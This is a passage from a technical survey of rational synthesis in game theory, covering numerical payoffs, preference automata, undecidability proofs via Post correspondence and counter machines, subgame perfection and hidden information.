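The same saving seems possible for parity objectives, although Bruyère and colleagues don't use it there. Prover also knows the colours of the current vertex, so the parity automaton could read them as input and track only the hidden situations. The final game would be polynomial in the size of the graph and exponential in the number of colours. For Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, which have only two colours, the problem would take polynomial time with a fixed number of agents, as it does for Nash equilibrium.

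This improvement matters for LTL. Bruyère and colleagues say that their method takes doubly exponential time for LTL objectives, but their general bound doesn't imply this. Translating the objectives into parity automata can make the graph doubly exponential, so an algorithm that is exponential in the size of the graph can take triply exponential time. The translation produces only exponentially many colours, however, so if the algorithm is polynomial in the size of the graph and exponential only in the number of colours, the total is doubly exponential. The problem would then be 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for Nash equilibrium, with the lower bound coming from ordinary synthesis, which is the special case of an agent with the objective "true".

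The saving does not close the gap between PSPACE and 2EXPTIME for games with many agents. For Nash equilibrium, polynomial space was enough for the simplest objectives because each agent's status in the sets W and D could change at most twice along a play. Challenger's announcements have no such limit, because an agent declared a loser can become a winner again whenever Prover 2 overrides a different agent.

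## Numerical payoffs, general preferences and hidden information (2010–2026)

Ruling out empty threats doesn't help with agents who cannot win. A file-sharer whose partner never uploads still has no reason to refuse the suggestion to upload forever. A real user would refuse because uploading uses bandwidth, but a win-or-lose objective cannot express that some ways of losing are worse than others.

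### Grades instead of wins

Suppose the agent scores 2 points for downloading infinitely often, G F (d₁ ∧ u₀), and 1 point for uploading only finitely often, F G ¬u₁. The table shows the most it can score.

| The system's program | The agent uploads infinitely often | The agent eventually stops uploading |
|---|---|---|
| never upload | 0 | 1 |
| tit for tat | 2 | 1 |

The strange program now fails, because the agent gains a point by ignoring the suggestion. Tit for tat still works.

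In work from 2014–2016, Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi introduced goals in which each agent has several LTL formulas and receives an integer reward that depends on which of them the play satisfies. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig had already allowed payoffs from a finite lattice in 2010, and two payoffs in a lattice may be incomparable. For example, an agent that wants two files may prefer both to either one, but have no preference between getting only the first and getting only the second.

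Finitely many grades add little difficulty in principle. If the grades are ordered, an algorithm can treat "agent i gets at least grade v" as a separate win-or-lose objective for each v. A profile is an equilibrium if no agent can get a higher grade by deviating.

Almagor, Kupferman and Perelli (2018) used a logic that gives each run a value between 0 and 1. Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours*, illustrate this logic with the formula

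G (req → (grant ⊕ X grant))

where ⊕ is a weighted average, with weight 2/3 on the current step and 1/3 on the next. A request is worth 1 if the grant lasts for both steps, 2/3 if it comes only immediately, 1/3 if it comes only at the next step, and 0 if it comes at neither. The operator G takes the worst value over the whole run. Since the signals themselves are only on or off, each formula still has finitely many possible values.

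In the 2018 paper, the designer controls several agents, and only the agents outside the designer's control need an incentive to keep to their strategies. The cooperative problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is without grades. The paper's upper bound for the non-cooperative problem is 3EXPTIME. Kupferman and Shenwald later lowered the bound to 2EXPTIME, but only for win-or-lose objectives.

### Long-run averages

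An average payoff over an infinite run can take infinitely many values, so an algorithm can't check them one by one. Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin (2020), in *The Adversarial Stackelberg Value in Quantitative Games*, study this case for a system and one agent. The system announces its program, and the agent responds to maximise its own average. The *cooperative* value is the most the system can get if the designer picks among the agent's best responses. The *adversarial* value is the most it can guarantee if the agent may choose any of them.

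For example, suppose in every round the agent either stays or leaves for good. If it stays, the system chooses between *keep*, which earns the system 2 and the agent 0, and *give*, which earns the system 0 and the agent 2. If the agent leaves, it earns 1 and the system earns 0 in every later round.

| Share of rounds with *give* | System's average if the agent stays | Agent's average if it stays | Best responses | System's guarantee |
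|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.02 | 0.98 | leave | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | stay or leave | 0 |
| 51% | 0.98 | 1.02 | stay | 0.98 |
| 50.1% | 0.998 | 1.002 | stay | 0.998 |

The system can guarantee any amount below 1, so the adversarial value is 1, but no program attains it. To guarantee exactly 1, the system would have to make the agent indifferent, and an indifferent agent may leave. The cooperative value is also 1. The system attains it by giving in half the rounds, because the designer can suggest that the agent stay. Filiot and colleagues use a similar game to show that the adversarial value may be unattainable, whereas earlier work had shown that some program always attains the cooperative value.

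The agent may also have no best response. Suppose it can wait for k rounds before it enters a service, and the program then pays it 1 in k out of every k + 1 rounds. Waiting longer always raises its average, but waiting forever pays nothing. Filiot and colleagues therefore use ε-best responses, which come within ε of the most the agent could get. The value of a program π₀ is

the supremum, over all ε ≥ 0 for which ε-best responses exist, of the infimum of the system's payoff over all ε-best responses to π₀

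and the adversarial value is the supremum over all programs. If exact best responses exist, ε = 0 gives the highest guarantee and only they count.

### Finding the value from one play

To decide whether the adversarial value exceeds a number c, it is enough to look for a single play. Call a vertex (c, d)-bad if the agent can secure an average of at least d from there while holding the system to at most c. Filiot and colleagues prove that the value exceeds c exactly when some play has these properties:

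- the system's average is more than c;
- the agent's average is some number d;
- the play visits no (c, d)-bad vertex.

The system follows such a play as long as the agent does. If the agent leaves it, the system switches to a strategy that ensures either that the agent gets less than d or that the system gets more than c. This strategy exists because the play avoids bad vertices and the underlying two-player game is determined. An agent responding well gets at least d, so the system gets more than c.

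If c = 0.9 in the example, the play in which the system gives 51% of the time is suitable, because the agent averages 1.02 and could get only 1 by leaving. The play in which the system gives half the time is unsuitable, because the agent can leave, still average 1, and reduce the system's payoff to 0.

The search is in NP because a suitable play can always end up alternating between two simple cycles in fixed proportions, like *keep* and *give* here. An algorithm guesses the cycles, the proportions and a memoryless punishing strategy for each vertex along the play. Filiot and colleagues also compute the value itself by expressing the condition as a formula about real numbers with addition and order.

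Brice lists as an open problem whether non-cooperative synthesis with several agents and average payoffs is decidable, for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium. The problem is open even if the program must have finite memory. In that case, testing programs one by one would eventually find a solution if one existed, but the search might otherwise run forever.

### Discounted payoffs

A discounted payoff gives early steps more weight. For a factor λ between 0 and 1, a player who earns w₀, w₁, w₂, … receives

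w₀ + λw₁ + λ²w₂ + …

The agent now has a best response to every program, but exact comparisons lead to an open problem in arithmetic. This *target discounted-sum problem* is to decide whether a sequence in which every term is one of two given numbers can have a discounted sum of exactly t.

Take λ = 2/5, terms 0 and 1, and t = 1/2. The largest possible sum is 5/3. A sequence that starts with 0 therefore has a sum of at most 2/3, and one that starts with 1 has a sum of at least 1. The first term must be 0, and the rest must then have a sum of (1/2)/(2/5) = 5/4. The second term must therefore be 1. Continuing in this way forces the first twelve terms:

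0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1

The rest would then need a sum of about 0.787, but no sum can fall between 2/3 and 1, so the answer is "no". This kind of search eventually detects every "no", but no known method can confirm every "yes".

A three-agent game shows how this problem arises in rational synthesis. Agent 1 chooses the terms of the sequence and always earns 0. Agent 2 earns their discounted sum, and agent 3 earns the negative of that sum. Before the sequence starts, agent 2 can leave with t, and agent 3 can then leave with −t (both amounts adjusted for the discount). Agent 2 stays only if the sum is at least t, and agent 3 stays only if it is at most t. So an equilibrium in which nobody leaves exists if and only if some sequence has discounted sum t.

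If the system's goal is that nobody leaves, the cooperative problem has the same answer as the arithmetic problem. If its goal is that somebody leaves, the non-cooperative problem has the opposite answer. More generally, Brice proves that rational synthesis with discounted payoffs is at least as hard as the target problem. Filiot and colleagues avoid the difficulty by solving *gap* versions, which are still NP-hard but require the algorithm to be right only when the payoff is not too close to the threshold.

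### Energy games are undecidable

In an energy game, every edge adds to or subtracts from each player's balance, and a player wins if its balance never falls below zero. The objective is still win-or-lose, but none of the eight classes in the background section can express it, because a balance can grow without limit.

Brice shows that energy games can simulate a two-counter machine, a program with finitely many states that can increase two counters, test whether they are zero and decrease them if they are not. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine halts. The game has two agents for each counter, here called the reporter and the checker, whose balances both equal the counter. When the machine tests the counter, the reporter says whether it is zero:

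- If the reporter says "positive", both balances fall by 1. If the counter was in fact zero, the reporter loses, and it would have done better by staying at the start forever.
- If the reporter says "zero", the checker can pay 1 to leave the simulation. If the counter was in fact positive, the checker can afford this and wins.

A fifth agent, Witness, makes no choices and loses only if the simulation reaches the machine's final state. The checkers also lose if it does, so a checker would gain by leaving after a false report of "zero". All reports are therefore true in any equilibrium that reaches the final state, and Witness loses in some equilibrium exactly when the machine halts.

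Adding a system that controls nothing and wins when Witness wins turns this into a synthesis problem. The system has only one program, which wins in every equilibrium exactly when the machine runs forever. Non-cooperative synthesis is therefore undecidable, and so is checking whether a given program wins in every equilibrium.

### Preferences that compare two plays

*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* takes a more general approach, without numerical payoffs. Each player has a deterministic parity automaton that reads two plays x and y, one vertex from each at every step, and accepts if the player prefers y to x.

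For example, suppose an agent wants to reach a target as early as possible. Its automaton needs three states:

1. It waits as long as neither play has reached the target.
2. If y reaches the target first, it moves to a state where it accepts.
3. If x reaches the target first, or both reach it at once, it moves to a state where it rejects.

It also rejects if it waits forever, since neither play is then better.

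These automata can express all the win-or-lose classes in the background section, combinations of several criteria, and discounted payoffs if 1/λ is an integer. The preferences may be incomplete or even circular. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can deviate to a play it prefers. An equilibrium may not exist even with one agent. For example, an agent that wants to reach its target as late as possible, but regards never reaching it as the worst result, can always improve by waiting one more step. The system's requirement is a fixed lasso, and the system succeeds if it prefers the outcome to that lasso.

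Cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete for these preferences. As with win-or-lose objectives, the algorithm looks for one play ρ from which no agent can profitably deviate. An alternating automaton reads ρ while simulating deviations by agent i. The automaton follows every choice when agent i moves and picks one choice as the punishment when another player moves. It accepts if agent i prefers none of the resulting plays to ρ.

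Each state of the automaton records only the current vertices of the two plays, whether they have separated, and a state of agent i's preference automaton. Its size is therefore polynomial, and checking whether it accepts any play takes polynomial space. The matching lower bound holds because deciding whether an equilibrium exists is already PSPACE-hard.

### Why the non-cooperative problem is undecidable

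In the non-cooperative problem, the algorithm has to find a whole strategy tree. With win-or-lose objectives, a tree automaton can check each branch separately, which makes the problem decidable. Here the agent compares branches, so the requirements on one branch depend on what the system does on others. The problem is undecidable even for two players, the system and one agent.

The proof uses the infinite Post correspondence problem. For each letter in a finite alphabet, the input gives two non-empty words, L and R. The problem is to find an infinite sequence of letters for which the L words, joined together, spell the same infinite word as the R words. For example:

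| Letter | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | ba | ab |

The sequence 1, 2, 2, 2, … is a solution because both sides spell ababab…. No algorithm can decide for every input whether such a sequence exists.

In the corresponding game, the system picks a letter in each round, and the agent continues or takes a left or right exit. If the agent takes the left exit in round k, where the system picked aₖ, the play spells L(aₖ) and the system then writes an infinite word uₖ. At the right exit, the play spells R(aₖ) and the system writes vₖ. The agent has the following preferences, and no others:

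| The agent prefers | to | if |
|---|---|---|
| left exit 1 | never leaving | always |
| right exit 1 | left exit 1 | L(a₁)u₁ = R(a₁)v₁ |
| left exit k | left exit k + 1 | uₖ = L(aₖ₊₁)uₖ₊₁ |
| right exit k + 1 | right exit k | vₖ = R(aₖ₊₁)vₖ₊₁ |

A finite automaton can check these equations because the words it compares are out of step by only a bounded number of letters.

The system prefers nothing to the given lasso, so its program succeeds only if there is no equilibrium. If the Post problem has a solution, the system picks that sequence and writes the matching words at every exit. All the equations then hold, and the exits form an endless chain in which the agent prefers each one to the one before:

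… left 3, left 2, left 1, right 1, right 2, right 3, …

The agent also prefers left exit 1 to never leaving, so it can always improve and no equilibrium exists.

Conversely, if no equilibrium exists, then for every exit there is an alternative the agent prefers, so all the equations hold. The equations for the left exits give u₁ = L(a₂)L(a₃)…, and those for the right exits give v₁ = R(a₂)R(a₃)…. The equation linking the two first exits then implies that the letters solve the Post problem.

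This proof relies on counting a program as successful when no equilibrium exists, but a small change removes that reliance. In the changed game, the agent first chooses between the original game and a vertex called *safe*, where the play stays forever. The system is satisfied only if the agent chooses *safe*, and the agent has no preference between *safe* and any other play. Choosing *safe* is then always an equilibrium, and a program works exactly when there is no other equilibrium. The problem is therefore undecidable even if the definition requires an equilibrium to exist.

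The construction needs intransitive preferences. The agent may prefer left exit 1 to left exit 2 and left exit 2 to left exit 3, but it never prefers left exit 1 to left exit 3. The proof therefore leaves the transitive case open.

A variant in which one letter must occur infinitely often shows that the problem is harder than the halting problem. No procedure can confirm every "yes" answer, even one that is allowed to run forever when the answer is "no".

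### Checking a program is still possible

To check a given program with finite memory, the algorithm again only has to look for one equilibrium outcome that violates the system's requirement. It can do this in polynomial space using the alternating automaton, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. The table compares this result with Brice's results for checking a program against all Nash equilibria.

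| Payoffs or preferences | Check a program | Find a program |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | coNP-complete | open for several agents |
| Discounted sum | at least as hard as the complement of the target problem | at least as hard as the target problem |
| Energy | undecidable | undecidable |
| Preference automata | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

Checking all the programs that a machine with open choices allows is also PSPACE-complete. But it is undecidable whether each of those programs has at least one equilibrium that satisfies the requirement. Finding a counterexample, a program whose equilibria all violate the requirement, is a non-cooperative synthesis problem.

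### Subgame perfection with a few outcomes

Undecidability has so far come from payoffs or preferences that distinguish infinitely many plays. In *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, from September 2026, each player again sorts the plays into only finitely many classes. A parity automaton recognizes each class, and the player may have any preferences among the classes.

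With more than two classes, subgame-perfect equilibria may not exist. Take the earlier game in which two agents take turns to stop or pass, but let them rank the results as follows, from worst to best:

- Agent 1: nobody stops, agent 1 stops, agent 2 stops.
- Agent 2: agent 1 stops, agent 2 stops, nobody stops.

If agent 1 planned to pass forever, agent 2 would do the same, and agent 1 would do better by stopping. So agent 1 must plan to stop at some point. Agent 2 would then stop first to avoid its worst result. But if agent 2 is going to stop, agent 1 does better by passing. So no pair of plans is stable after every history. A program can therefore succeed simply because no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists, which can't happen in turn-based parity games.

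The paper proves that deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives every player at least a specified result is EXPTIME-complete. This holds even for two players, and also when each player has only three classes. For Nash equilibrium, the problem is EXPTIME-complete in general but PSPACE-complete if the number of classes per player is fixed.

These results concern the existence of equilibria. As with parity objectives, adding a player who takes over the system's objective extends the upper bound to cooperative synthesis. The non-cooperative problem needs a different method.

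### Players who cannot see everything

All the algorithms so far assume that players see the whole history. In a game with hidden information, some positions look the same to a player, so its strategy must prescribe the same move after histories it can't tell apart. This restriction alone can remove all equilibria. For example, if agent 2 can't see agent 1's choice, a turn-based game can become the matching game, which has no equilibrium.

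Hidden information makes rational synthesis undecidable in general. In *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*, Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020) trace this to an older result that no algorithm can decide whether two allies who see different things have strategies that are sure to reach a target against a hostile third player.

The usual proof makes the allies simulate a Turing machine. The third player privately tells each ally when to start reciting the steps of the machine's computation, and catches them if their answers are inconsistent. Neither ally knows when the other started, so they can avoid being caught only if both recite the true computation. The allies can therefore reach their target if and only if the machine halts.

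This is a special case of cooperative rational synthesis. The system and agent 1 are allies with the same objective, φ₀, and the third player has the objective ¬φ₀, as in the reduction from ordinary synthesis.

The problem becomes decidable if the players' information forms a hierarchy, meaning that of any two players, one sees everything the other sees. Berthon and colleagues prove this by attaching an observation to each strategy quantifier in Strategy Logic. Their algorithm works if the observations become finer, or stay the same, from the outermost quantifier inwards. The cooperative formula begins with a block of "there exists" quantifiers, which the designer can order from the least informed player to the most informed. The non-cooperative formula begins with ∃y₀ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ, which puts the system's strategy first, so the agents must also see at least as much as the system.

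This includes the case where only the system lacks information and the agents see everything. A designer who doesn't know what the agents can see can assume this case. Against fixed, deterministic strategies, a deviation is a sequence of moves that an agent can carry out without observing anything. So every Nash equilibrium among poorly informed agents is still an equilibrium if they see everything, and a program that works in all equilibria of fully informed agents also works for poorly informed ones.

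For the same reason, a single agent's own observations don't matter. As in Kupferman and Shenwald's analysis of a single agent, either the agent wins in some play that the program allows, or it wins in none. The algorithm only has to look for a program that satisfies one of these two conditions and depends solely on what the system observes. Methods for ordinary synthesis with hidden information can already do this, so the one-agent problem is decidable even without a hierarchy.

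Rational synthesis is also decidable when all actions are public. Players may start with different private information, but everything they learn during play is visible to all. Berthon and colleagues cite an algorithm for an extension of Strategy Logic on such systems. The algorithm covers both versions of rational synthesis, because Strategy Logic can express them. The undecidability proof does not apply here because its allies depend on private messages, which public actions rule out.
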